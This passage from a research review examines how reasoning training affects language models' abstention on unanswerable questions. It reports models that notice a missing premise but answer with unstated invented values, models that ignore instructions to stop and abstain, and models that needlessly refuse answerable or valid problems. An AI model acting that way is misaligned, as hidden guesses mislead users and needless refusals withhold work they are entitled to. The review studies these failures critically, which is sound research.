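| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 | 50.6 | 47.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.9 | 47.0 | 43.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1 | 48.0 | 30.8 | −17.2 |

Reinforcement learning lowered recall in all six rows, and among the models of Li and colleagues, smaller models lost more. Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "almost erases" the Llama model's gain from fine-tuning. In fact, the model's recall ended well below its level before fine-tuning, though it kept nearly two thirds of the recall it had just before the GRPO stage. The Llama model differs from the others in family, in size and in having been instruction-tuned at the start, so the comparison can't show which of these made it more vulnerable.

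The measured fall also depends on the choice of baseline checkpoint. All three Qwen3 models abstained more after the full training procedure than before it, because fine-tuning on traces raised abstention more than reinforcement learning lowered it. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would therefore miss the fall during reinforcement learning.

When Li and colleagues told the models that they could abstain, the GRPO stage made even less difference to the Qwen3 models. Recall fell from 50.8% to 49.9% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 65.7% to 63.4% in the 4-billion-parameter one. The Llama model again lost more, with its F1 score down 9.2 points. The models of Song and colleagues also had permission to abstain, so permission alone can't explain why they did so badly.

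The choice of test is a more likely reason for the gap. Song and colleagues used altered math problems, which closely resemble the ones the models had trained on, while AbstentionBench averages over 20 datasets, most of which have nothing to do with math. If abstention falls most on questions that resemble the training problems, a broad average will show a smaller drop. But the experiments also differ in the models, the training before reinforcement learning and the scoring, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

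Li and colleagues also tested whether earlier training affects the loss. Before the same fine-tuning and GRPO stages, they taught another set of the same models to compare two reasoning traces and decide which was more trustworthy. Reinforcement learning then raised recall by 0.4 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.7 points at 8 billion, 1.4 at 4 billion and 7.4 in the Llama model. So the loss depends partly on what a model has learned beforehand. Li and colleagues say the small gain at 14 billion may partly reflect chance in training and testing. The same may be true of the 2-point loss without the extra stage.

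Other recent work assumes the effect without measuring its size. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a reward only for success and a prompt that didn't mention guessing or caution. In one of the traces they print, the model considers several possibilities, then writes "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." The traces show the trained model guessing, but there is no abstention rate from before training to compare them with.

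None of these comparisons includes a leading closed model. To test one this way, outsiders would need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which companies do not normally release.

### A much larger fall under a harsher reward

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report a far steeper fall in *Abstain-R1*, though they used a non-standard reward. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 2,900 questions, drawn mainly from the datasets in AbstentionBench and from SUM. After fine-tuning on 4,600 examples, some of which showed how to abstain, the model abstained on 51.9% of unanswerable questions. A version trained with GRPO but "without unanswerable data" abstained on 4.4%.

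That label could mean that unanswerable questions were missing from only the GRPO stage, or from the fine-tuning stage too. If only the GRPO stage lacked them, 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed more than 47 points of newly taught abstention. If both stages lacked them, the natural comparison is with the original model, which abstained on 9.4%, and the fall is only 5 points.

On answerable problems, Liang and colleagues' reward penalized abstention more than an ordinary binary reward would, even when the model never solved the problem. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.2, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.2 and the abstention has −0.8. With a binary reward, all five responses would earn 0, so the group would have no effect.

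In their results, the original model also abstained on 18.8% of answerable questions, twice its rate on unanswerable ones, so its few abstentions were no sign that it could recognise a faulty question. Training without unanswerable data cut these needless abstentions to 0.5% and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 67.5%. Some of the caution that training removes is therefore unhelpful. Song and colleagues do not report needless abstentions, so it is unclear how much of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's initial 30% abstention rate was caution of this kind.

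### Could the scoring or faulty problems produce the fall?

The starting rates that Song and colleagues reported were probably too low, because exact match accepts only "I don't know", which is an odd answer when the model has understood the problem and the problem itself is flawed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained at most 20% of the time on average over three test sets and 30% of the time on UMWP, so its rate on SelfAware, another of the three, could be no more than about 30%. Liang and colleagues got 71.2% from the same model, before further training, on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, though they used a different prompt and also counted other direct expressions of uncertainty.

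Strict exact-match scoring could have made the measured fall in abstention too small or too large. If training also removed abstentions phrased in ways that exact match missed, the true fall is larger than the measured one. But if the trained models more often pointed out the missing condition and then put a formula or a conditional answer in the box, the true fall is smaller. Rescoring the same responses with a judge would settle this. Kirichenko and colleagues and Li and colleagues also found falls using model judges, so the direction of the effect does not depend on exact match.

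Mislabelled problems can also lower a model's abstention score. If a problem labelled unanswerable does have an answer, a model that learns to solve it will stop abstaining, and its score will fall even though it has improved. Even the examples that Song and colleagues printed include a doubtful case. It says that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and asks, "What is the previous angle?" One could reasonably take this to mean the angle just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees.

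In another example, about a polynomial, the altered conditions require the same value to be both 1 and 0. No such polynomial exists, so the problem is correctly labeled unanswerable. But the change affects only the last terms of two long lists, and a reader could easily take it for a misprint and solve the problem the writer apparently meant. Ideally, a model would point out the contradiction and then answer the corrected problem. Exact-match scoring would count that response as a failure to abstain.

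Mislabelled problems cannot fully explain the largest falls. If 13% of the UMWP problems were mislabelled, the error rate that reviewers found for o3-mini's alterations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on all of these before training and none afterwards, that would account for 13 of the 22 points. This estimate is probably too high, since people altered the UMWP problems by hand. The falls of 1 to 4 points on AbstentionBench are less secure, because they could arise if a few percent of the questions were mislabelled and the models learned to solve them during training. Li and colleagues audited that benchmark and partly blame label errors for larger models scoring hardly any better than small ones.

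## Do released reasoning models abstain less than the models they were built from?

Abstention falls much more in comparisons of released reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones than in most of the checkpoint comparisons above. Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to compare DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Developers made both reasoning models by trace distillation, so the results show the effect of training on another model's reasoning traces.

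To build the benchmark, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 datasets and kept those in which abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. They took at most 3,500 questions from each. They used the answerable questions in these datasets to measure accuracy and over-abstention.

The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of just 150 responses, so the true agreement rate could be about 5 points higher or lower. The judge's errors probably did not create the gaps in the table below, because if it errs equally often on both models in a pair, its errors make the gap between their recalls look smaller. But none of the 150 responses came from a reasoning model, so equal error rates are an assumption.

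| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

The average fall of 24% given in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. It is the average of a 20-point difference for the Llama pair and a 28-point difference for the Qwen pair. In relative terms, the R1 model's recall was 30% lower than its counterpart's and s1.1's was 39% lower, an average of about 35%.

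An average of two pairs can't show how much the loss varies between reasoning models. Qwen2.5 32B also had the highest average recall of all 20 models in the study, so s1.1 had more recall to lose than most. Still, both losses are large compared with the accuracy gains of 3 and 5 points.

### Math and science questions

Kirichenko and colleagues used four datasets to test whether reasoning models do better on math and science, the subjects they practise most. One was UMWP, and they made the other three from GSM8K, the math questions in MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For these three, they picked problems with text before the final question and made a second copy of each with that text deleted. This is cruder than removing one premise, because often almost nothing remains.

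Both reasoning models abstained less than their counterparts on these datasets too. The R1 model had lower abstention recall on all four, and it was clearly more accurate than Llama 3.3 only on the GPQA questions. It was slightly less accurate on GSM8K and UMWP, where Llama 3.3 already got more than 97% of the answerable problems right.

One of the altered MMLU questions asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, and offers four speeds. It gives neither the length of the ladder nor the speed of its foot, so any of the four could be right. The reasoning trace from s1.1 includes a remark that the length is missing and that the user may have forgotten to include it. The model then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and worked backwards from the options. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second and did not mention the missing information.

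### Longer reasoning and forced answers

Kirichenko and colleagues gave each reasoning model about 4,000 tokens to reason. If a model had not finished by then, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and had it answer. They also reran s1.1 with limits of 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but recall did not improve on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP.

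The R1 model showed a similar pattern on the GPQA and MMLU questions, where accuracy generally rose and recall generally fell. On GSM8K and UMWP, the limit made little difference because the model usually stopped by itself, often within 512 tokens.

Further reasoning may reduce a model's tendency to abstain, or a model that has to stop early may abstain because it hasn't found an answer yet. In the second case, it might also abstain more often on answerable questions, and part of its higher recall would come from general caution. The results for these runs include accuracy and recall but not over-abstention, so they don't show which explanation is right.

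OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Its users can't set a token limit, but they can choose a level of reasoning effort. The table shows its recall, in percent, on the altered questions.

| Reasoning effort | GPQA | GSM8K | MMLU math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63 | 96 | 71 |
| Medium (default) | 78 | 95 | 70 |
| High | 60 | 95 | 68 |

A higher effort setting made almost no difference on GSM8K and slightly lowered recall on MMLU. The default setting did best by a wide margin on GPQA. OpenAI does not disclose what the setting changes, so these figures are hard to interpret. On the whole benchmark, o1 had an average recall of 66%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B, and an accuracy of 80%. The study has no instruction-tuned counterpart for o1, so it can't show whether reasoning training lowered o1's recall. However, o1 reasons at length and still abstained far more often than the two distilled models.

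The token limit could have exaggerated the fall in abstention in both pairs. It hardly affected the instruction-tuned models, since 99.8% of the responses from non-reasoning models were shorter than 4,000 tokens, but a reasoning model might have abstained if it had been able to finish. The limit probably cut short the ladder example and a biology example from the same model, since both printed traces break off in mid-sentence. Kirichenko and colleagues also added the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, following its developers' method. This encourages the model to answer, and Qwen2.5 received no such cue.

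However, forced stops are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Lower limits force more stops, so if they did explain it, recall would have been worst at 512 tokens, which it wasn't. The R1 model also abstained less than Llama 3.3 on GSM8K and UMWP, where it usually finished well within the limit. The added cue is harder to rule out because s1.1 received it at every limit. Giving Qwen2.5 the same cue, or letting s1.1 finish without it, would be a simple test.

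### Six more pairs, with a warning

Tsvilodub and colleagues did not force answers at all. They let each model write up to 10,000 tokens, and in a later part of the study, four reasoning models averaged only 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, so few responses can have reached that limit. They compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six open models:

- Qwen3 4B
- Qwen3 32B
- Olmo 3.1 32B
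- Falcon-H1 7B
- Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters
- Llama 3.1 8B, whose reasoning version is another DeepSeek R1 distillation

The test used 500 samples from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set based on QuestBench, a benchmark that includes grade-school math problems with one necessary value removed. The system prompt included a warning that the task might not contain enough information and an instruction to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as the model noticed this. A model that guessed despite these instructions could hardly have assumed that the user wanted a guess.

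Tsvilodub and colleagues compared how often models answer answerable questions correctly with how often they abstain on unanswerable ones. They found a larger gap between these success rates in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned ones (logistic regression, β = 1.67, 95% credible interval 1.54 to 1.80). The coefficient is the logarithm of a ratio of odds (a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1). It implies that the odds of answering correctly, divided by the odds of abstaining correctly, are about 5.3 times as large for reasoning models (e^1.67 ≈ 5.3, interval 4.7 to 6.0).

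The same β can arise in quite different ways. In this made-up example, an instruction-tuned model succeeds on 70% of both kinds of question, and either of the reasoning models would give β = 1.67.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning model that abstains less | 80% | 43% |
| Reasoning model that only answers better | 92.5% | 70% |

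The coefficient therefore doesn't show by itself that reasoning models abstain less. But Tsvilodub and colleagues report that the reasoning versions performed worse on unanswerable questions, which suggests that better answering doesn't fully explain the coefficient. They also found that every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on average, though four of the six pairs accounted for that result.

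They conclude that reasoning training causes the gap. It probably causes at least part of it, but two versions of a model can differ in more than their reasoning training. The comparison also covers only open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### How people did on the same kind of question

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 questions to people, half of them unanswerable. They recruited 126 native English speakers online and excluded everyone who failed any part of an attention check, which left 83. Each participant saw six questions, three of each kind. For each question, they chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

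The participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and more often than the reasoning models abstained on them. The participants' odds of success were about 2.8 times the models' (β = 1.03). They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

But the test was easier for the participants. They saw an example of an unanswerable question beforehand, had a button for marking questions unanswerable, and read a reminder of what the button meant on every screen. The models had to write their own responses, which another model judged. Tsvilodub and colleagues had also selected the 24 questions for sounding natural. Excluding a third of the participants probably left the more careful ones.

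People were also better at recognising answerable questions than unanswerable ones, and only three of the reasoning models had a gap between the two that was probably larger. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the study exploratory and treat it as a reference point. It can't establish how much better people are at this in general.

### Newer and closed models

Tests of newer models rarely include an instruction-tuned counterpart. They can show how often a model abstains, but not whether reasoning training changed that.

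Gu, Li and colleagues, in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested open and closed models that they call frontier models. The models' abstention rates on underspecified questions ranged from 18.6% to 41.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had the lowest rate, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on 21.1%. Both are open models from 2025, and neither was among the strongest when the paper appeared in May 2026. The text gives individual rates only for these two, so the range is weak evidence about the best closed models.

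Both models answered every well-specified question, and got 91.8% and 97.5% of them right. Their low abstention rates may be partly due to the choice of test. Gu and colleagues combined the missing-premise problems of Fan and colleagues with four parts of AbstentionBench. One of these, MediQ, consists of multiple-choice medical questions, and its unanswerable versions leave out all the information about the patient. In the original study, models almost never abstained on these unanswerable versions.

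Scores on UMWP alone are higher. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a recall of 67.9% for GPT-5.2 and 62.3% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on its page *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, with entries dated May 2026. None of the three abstained on an answerable problem. The recall figures match 36, 33 and 33 out of 53 problems, and the page's accuracy figures fit a further 47 answerable ones, so the test was probably the 100-question subset that Kirichenko and colleagues offer for quick runs. With 53 problems, a recall of 62% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Even so, these models apparently answered about a third of the problems that had no answer.

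The closest thing to a paired comparison for a closed model comes from *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests abstention with and without document search. Its unanswerable questions are about material published after a chosen cut-off date. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined them.

| Access to documents | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.0% | 6.7% |
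| One search | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Repeated searches | 84.0% | 62.0% |

The 38-point fall without search is larger than either fall on AbstentionBench. But this experiment compares two settings of one model, so it shows the effect of reasoning before a reply, not of training a model to reason. The questions also depend on recent facts, and a model that can detect a missing premise may still fail to detect that its knowledge is out of date.

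Some of the latest models abstain very often, even when a correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one and tested them again. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions. Removing the correct option raised Astra's rate by 11.1 points, the largest rise of any model, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 10.8 points. Abstention rates therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available. The difficulty of the subject may partly explain this, since a model that doesn't know the answer has a good reason to abstain even when the correct option is there.

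*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, published in October 2026, reports similar trouble with engineering problems.

Researchers in that study wrote 80 problems about loaded beams and disks, half of them flawed, and tried several answer formats. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash both gave full answers to some of the flawed problems. Gemini did so 11 times in two of the formats, and none of those replies stated the limit that the problem violated. GPT-6-Luna also rejected too many valid problems to pass the study's check for false alarms.

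In the tests reported in *Abstain-R1*, stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. So some models from late 2026 still answer questions that have no answer, but the evidence doesn't show whether their reasoning training made this problem better or worse.

### When an answer serves the user better

All these scores count abstaining as the right response, but an answer with a stated assumption may be more useful to the user. Someone who asks "Who is the prime minister?" probably means their own country's. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that people who answered unanswerable questions often made assumptions like this. The reasoning models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a typical campus has, and calculate with it. The user can't be expected to accept such a number, and may not notice it if the final answer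 leaves it out.

This objection matters more when the scoring is strict. The AbstentionBench judge can accept an answer with a clear caveat, so most of the failures it records should be answers without a warning. Gu and colleagues were stricter when they checked their judge by hand, and told annotators to count a response as a failure if it assumed unstated conditions. Some of the responses behind their low rates may therefore have been reasonable.

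A bare refusal can also be unhelpful. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes flawed problems that its makers had rejected during quality control. On these, a model gets credit only if it recognises that the problem is ill-posed or underspecified, ideally with a short explanation. Refusing without engaging with the mathematics counts as wrong.

A missing fact sometimes makes no difference to the answer. For example, if a patient's clinical score is already high enough to require treatment, and further results could only raise it, a missing test result can't change the decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell such cases from those where the missing information matters. Recent models answered too early in some cases and abstained needlessly in others, although they could explain the scoring rules correctly.

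An example in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) shows how hard it can be to classify a response. The problem describes a beam resting on a bed that can push the beam up but can't hold it down. One end should lift off, but a gauge reading given in the problem contradicts this. GPT-6-Astra reported that it could not solve the problem and explained the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the end stayed in contact with the bed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading.

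Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading "is inconsistent with the stated no-tension Winkler model", the standard name for such a bed. It then gave a solution that did not use the reading and marked the problem as solved. The study counts this as a failure to reject the problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the contradiction and might find the solution useful, but a program that checked only the status would treat the problem as solved.

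## What happens in the reasoning when a premise is missing?

When a premise is missing, a reasoning model usually writes a longer trace than it would for the intact problem. In many of these traces, the model mentions the gap early on but answers anyway. Estimates of the share of traces that mention the gap range from under half to all, partly because researchers count different things as noticing.

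### How much longer the traces become

Fan and colleagues built four sets of defective problems. For the easiest set, a program combined numbers, letters and operators into 50 formulas such as ln(a + b), leaving at least one letter in each without a value. They also shuffled the stories and questions in SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems, and kept 300 mismatched pairs. In one, a story about Paco's cookies ends with "How many pencils does she have?" They took GSM8K problems that state two or three numbers, deleted one number from each, and kept 582 after people removed those that were still solvable. Finally, they removed a premise by hand from 58 competition problems.

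The comparison of response lengths relies on the GSM8K and competition sets, because only those include the intact original problems. Fan and colleagues used no system prompt and did not tell the models that a problem might be defective. The table shows average response lengths on GSM8K, in tokens.

| Model | Intact problem | Premise missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 0.95 |
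| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 246 | 219 | 0.9 |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 |

The two instruction-tuned models wrote slightly less when a number was missing, while every reasoning model wrote more. The competition problems gave a similar picture for R1, whose average rose from 3,200 to 7,268 tokens, and for GPT-4o, which went from 472 to 487. (Fan and colleagues print identical intact-problem lengths for s1.1 and QwQ-32B on both sets, so at least one of those models' figures is probably a copying error.)

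Later tests found smaller increases. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 1,687 tokens on well-specified questions and 2,606 on underspecified ones, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking went only from 2,659 to 2,839. The four reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 1,055 tokens on answerable questions and 1,261 on unanswerable ones, though the instruction to stop as soon as a gap appeared may have kept the traces short. Both teams also used a wider mix of questions than Fan and colleagues, so it isn't clear that newer models have improved.

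### What fills the extra text

Fan and colleagues counted some telltale words in the GSM8K responses. Longer responses contain more of almost any word, so the last two columns below show R1's counts divided by its average response length.

| Words in R1's responses | Intact | Premise missing | Intact, per 1,000 tokens | Premise missing, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps", "maybe", "might" and similar | 4.3 | 44.7 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
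| "alternatively" | 1.7 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| "but" | 7.3 | 49.4 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| "wait" | 3.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| "check" | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Words that introduce a guess or another possibility became about four times as common, while "check" became less common. Word counts are a crude measure, but the extra text seems to consist more of new guesses than of verification.

Fan and colleagues identify five recurring moves in a sample trace: rereading the question, recalling relevant knowledge, proposing an assumption, doubting the reasoning so far, and pausing to check it. R1's response to the problem about Kyle's book shows most of them. R1 soon wrote that the problem gives no discount. It then considered whether the question was about sales tax, whether an earlier question had stated the discount, and whether this was a trick, and it repeatedly went back to the wording. Dozens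 of paragraphs later, it assumed a 25% discount, which makes the original price $26. The final answer calls this "a common assumption", so the user could at least see where the number came from.

Other traces include more far-fetched guesses. When s1.1 was asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, its trace included interpretations based on a mathematical constant, the number of letters in the word "gamma" and the positions of the letters in the Greek alphabet. The model finally treated both symbols as Greek numerals and answered 3 + 60 = 63.

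To measure repetition, Fan and colleagues split s1.1's responses into paragraphs, converted each paragraph into a vector representing its meaning, and compared the vectors in pairs. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.45 on intact problems and 0.50 on those with a missing premise. The similarities varied much less when a premise was missing (a variance of 0.0008, compared with 0.0079 on intact problems).

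This is modest evidence of repetition, because the comparison uses only responses of more than 50 paragraphs. On average, s1.1 wrote 29 paragraphs for intact problems and 80 for defective ones, so the intact responses in the comparison are unusually long and may themselves be repetitive. There were probably also fewer of them, which would make their average noisier and could explain part of the difference in variance.

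### Noticing the gap without abstaining

Fan and colleagues then tested whether the models had noticed that something was missing. GPT-4o read each trace paragraph by paragraph and judged whether each paragraph expressed doubt about an unspecified condition. A trace counted as suspicious if at least one paragraph did. By this measure, R1 expressed suspicion on 95.5% of the defective GSM8K problems, on average at about the second of 54 paragraphs, but it abstained on only 16.5%. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can tell that a question is unsolvable but do not "dare" to abstain.

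Gu and colleagues define three measures for this gap:

- The detection rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the reasoning recognises that a condition is missing or ambiguous.
- The overall abstention rate is another name for abstention recall.
- Abstention given detection is the number of responses that both detect the gap and abstain, divided by the number that detect it.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the missing premise in 45.3% of these questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Gu and colleagues estimated how often each model abstained after detecting the missing premise by dividing its abstention rate by its detection rate, which gives 41.1% and about 40%, respectively. The division is valid only if every response that abstained had also detected the missing premise. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions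 and found that this was true of all of them.

If the same holds for the models in Fan and colleagues' study, the responses in both studies fall into three groups. The table shows the percentage in each group.

| Model | Study | Did not notice | Noticed, did not abstain | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Fan | 4.5 | 79.0 | 16.5 |
| s1.1 32B | Fan | 0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Fan | 16.7 | 58.7 | 24.6 |
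| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Gu | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Gu | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

The two studies found similar abstention rates but point to different problems. In the first, the model expressed some doubt before almost every failure to abstain. In the second, the DeepSeek model never recognised the missing premise in about two thirds of its failures, and the Qwen model never did in 60% of its own. Making a model act on what it notices would not help with those failures.

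Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions, since Gu and colleagues included history, science and medicine as well as mathematics. They also used a stricter test, in which a judge read the whole response and decided whether the model had detected the missing conditions, instead of looking for one doubtful paragraph.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identify missing information within about the first quarter of a trace. They used a judge model to label whether each sentence stated that information was missing. The models had been instructed to stop and abstain at that point, but they continued reasoning for the rest of the trace.

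### What the activations reveal

Bottman and Oblomkov used their probes only on problems that had an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on unanswerable mathematics problems. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models to make no extra assumptions and, if a problem could not be solved, to answer "I don't know" and give a reason.

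Failures fall into two classes. In a "hallucinated answer", the model fills in what is missing and gives a result. In "cognitive fixation", the model is still reasoning when it reaches the 10,000-token limit. The table shows the percentage of each outcome on 284 unanswerable competition problems from SUM and 300 easier unanswerable problems from UMWP.

| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: invented answer | SUM: never finished | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: invented answer | UMWP: never finished |
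|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 30.7 | 53.3 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 | 80.0 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 17.9 | 27.8 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 0.3 |

On the hard problems, all five models ran out of tokens more often than they invented an answer, so a low abstention score on SUM doesn't mean that a model guessed every time it didn't abstain. The models also solved only 61 to 70% of the intact SUM problems, and they may have run out of tokens on some of those too because the mathematics was hard.

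Liu and colleagues next interrupted the failed traces at many points and made the model give its final answer immediately. In more than half of the traces that never finished, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at least once. It also did so in a fair share of the traces that ended in an invented answer, especially in the larger models. But a long trace gives a model many chances to say "I don't know" at least once, and the models said it less often when interrupted in these failed traces than in traces that ended in abstention.

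Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. But asking this reveals that the question has no answer, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the defect when told there is one. The model may not have noticed it before.

The probes avoid this problem because they add nothing to the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained one probe, a linear classifier, for each layer of each model, using activations from traces on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's output over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Given one problem of each kind, the best probe for each model identified the unanswerable one 88 to 94% of the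 time on SUM and 87 to 97% of the time on UMWP, which the probes had not trained on.

This is good evidence that the activations carry information about answerability, and the UMWP result makes it unlikely that the probes only picked up quirks in how o3-mini had rewritten the SUM problems. But the probes may be detecting that the model is stuck, since traces on defective problems contain far more hedging and abandoned attempts. The rise in accuracy over the course of a trace is equally consistent with this explanation and with the model increasingly registering that a premise is missing.

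A probe can also extract a distinction that the model does not use. Liu and colleagues had models answer SUM problems as soon as the probe classified them as unanswerable. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered "I don't know" in 24.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 48.3%. The models were also less confident in "I don't know" in traces that ended in failure than in those that ended in abstention. These results suggest that many of the failures involve a weak or unsettled suspicion, which is hard to reconcile with the title's claim that models err "knowingly".

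### How much of the doubt is a false alarm?

R1's trace about Kyle's book fits the idea that models detect that a problem has no answer but answer it anyway. Showing that this holds generally requires a comparison with answerable problems, because expressions of doubt are weak evidence of detection if a model produces them on every problem. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report how often their judges found suspicion or detection on answerable problems.

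A related kind of doubt is common when models work on solvable competition problems. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) attributes nearly 60% of cases on MATH-500, a set of such problems, to overthinking with self-doubt. The paper uses "self-doubt" to mean needless rechecking of the model's own work, which a model can do without questioning the problem.

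If models abstained at every doubt, they would also answer fewer solvable problems correctly. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues checked for an interim "I don't know" and, when one appeared, inserted a strict instruction to abstain if anything was missing. Accuracy on intact SUM problems fell for all five models, by up to 6 points. So the models sometimes said "I don't know" partway through problems they would otherwise have solved.

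The judges also produce false positives. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests a classifier for sentences that doubt earlier reasoning, using 200 doubtful sentences and 200 others. Its recall of 99.5% and precision of 89.24% imply that it wrongly flagged 24 of the 200 others, or 12%. If errors were independent at that rate, a trace of 20 sentences without any doubt would have a 92% chance of at least one flag. Fan and colleagues counted a trace after a single flag. They ran GPT-4o three times because they found its verdicts "not very stable".

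However, random errors can't explain this result. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 12% of paragraphs at random, the first flag would come at about the eighth paragraph on average, but for R1 it came at about the second. A systematic error is harder to rule out. The opening paragraphs of a trace often restate the question and discuss what it means. GPT-4o judged each paragraph without the question, so it might flag such openings even on problems with no missing premise.

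The judge used by Gu and colleagues had a different weakness, since its prompt included the fact that the question lacked necessary information. It agreed with human labels on 95.67% of 300 responses, but the annotators followed guidelines matching that prompt and could count implicit recognition of the gap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how much a leading prompt can matter in a test of models that look for errors in reasoning about images. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the judge found 90% of them but also flagged half of the flawless reasoning chains. With a broader prompt, it found 79% of omissions and flagged 20% of flawless chains. If the judge used by Gu and colleagues also over-counted, the models they tested noticed even fewer gaps than reported and acted on a larger share of those they noticed.

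Tsvilodub and colleagues give only one figure for their sentence judge, a balanced accuracy of 0.87, which averages its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't. If both were 87%, the judge would wrongly flag about one in eight of the sentences that don't mention missing information. The true point of recognition could then be later than a quarter of the way through the reasoning.

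Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested Liu and colleagues' probe method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a wider range of questions. When a probe signalled a gap, the method stopped the reasoning and told the model to abstain rather than assume anything. The model then abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions, which is much worse than the small losses of accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported for the models they tested. The 33.3% isn't the probe's false-alarm rate, because the model may have abstained on some of these questions anyway.

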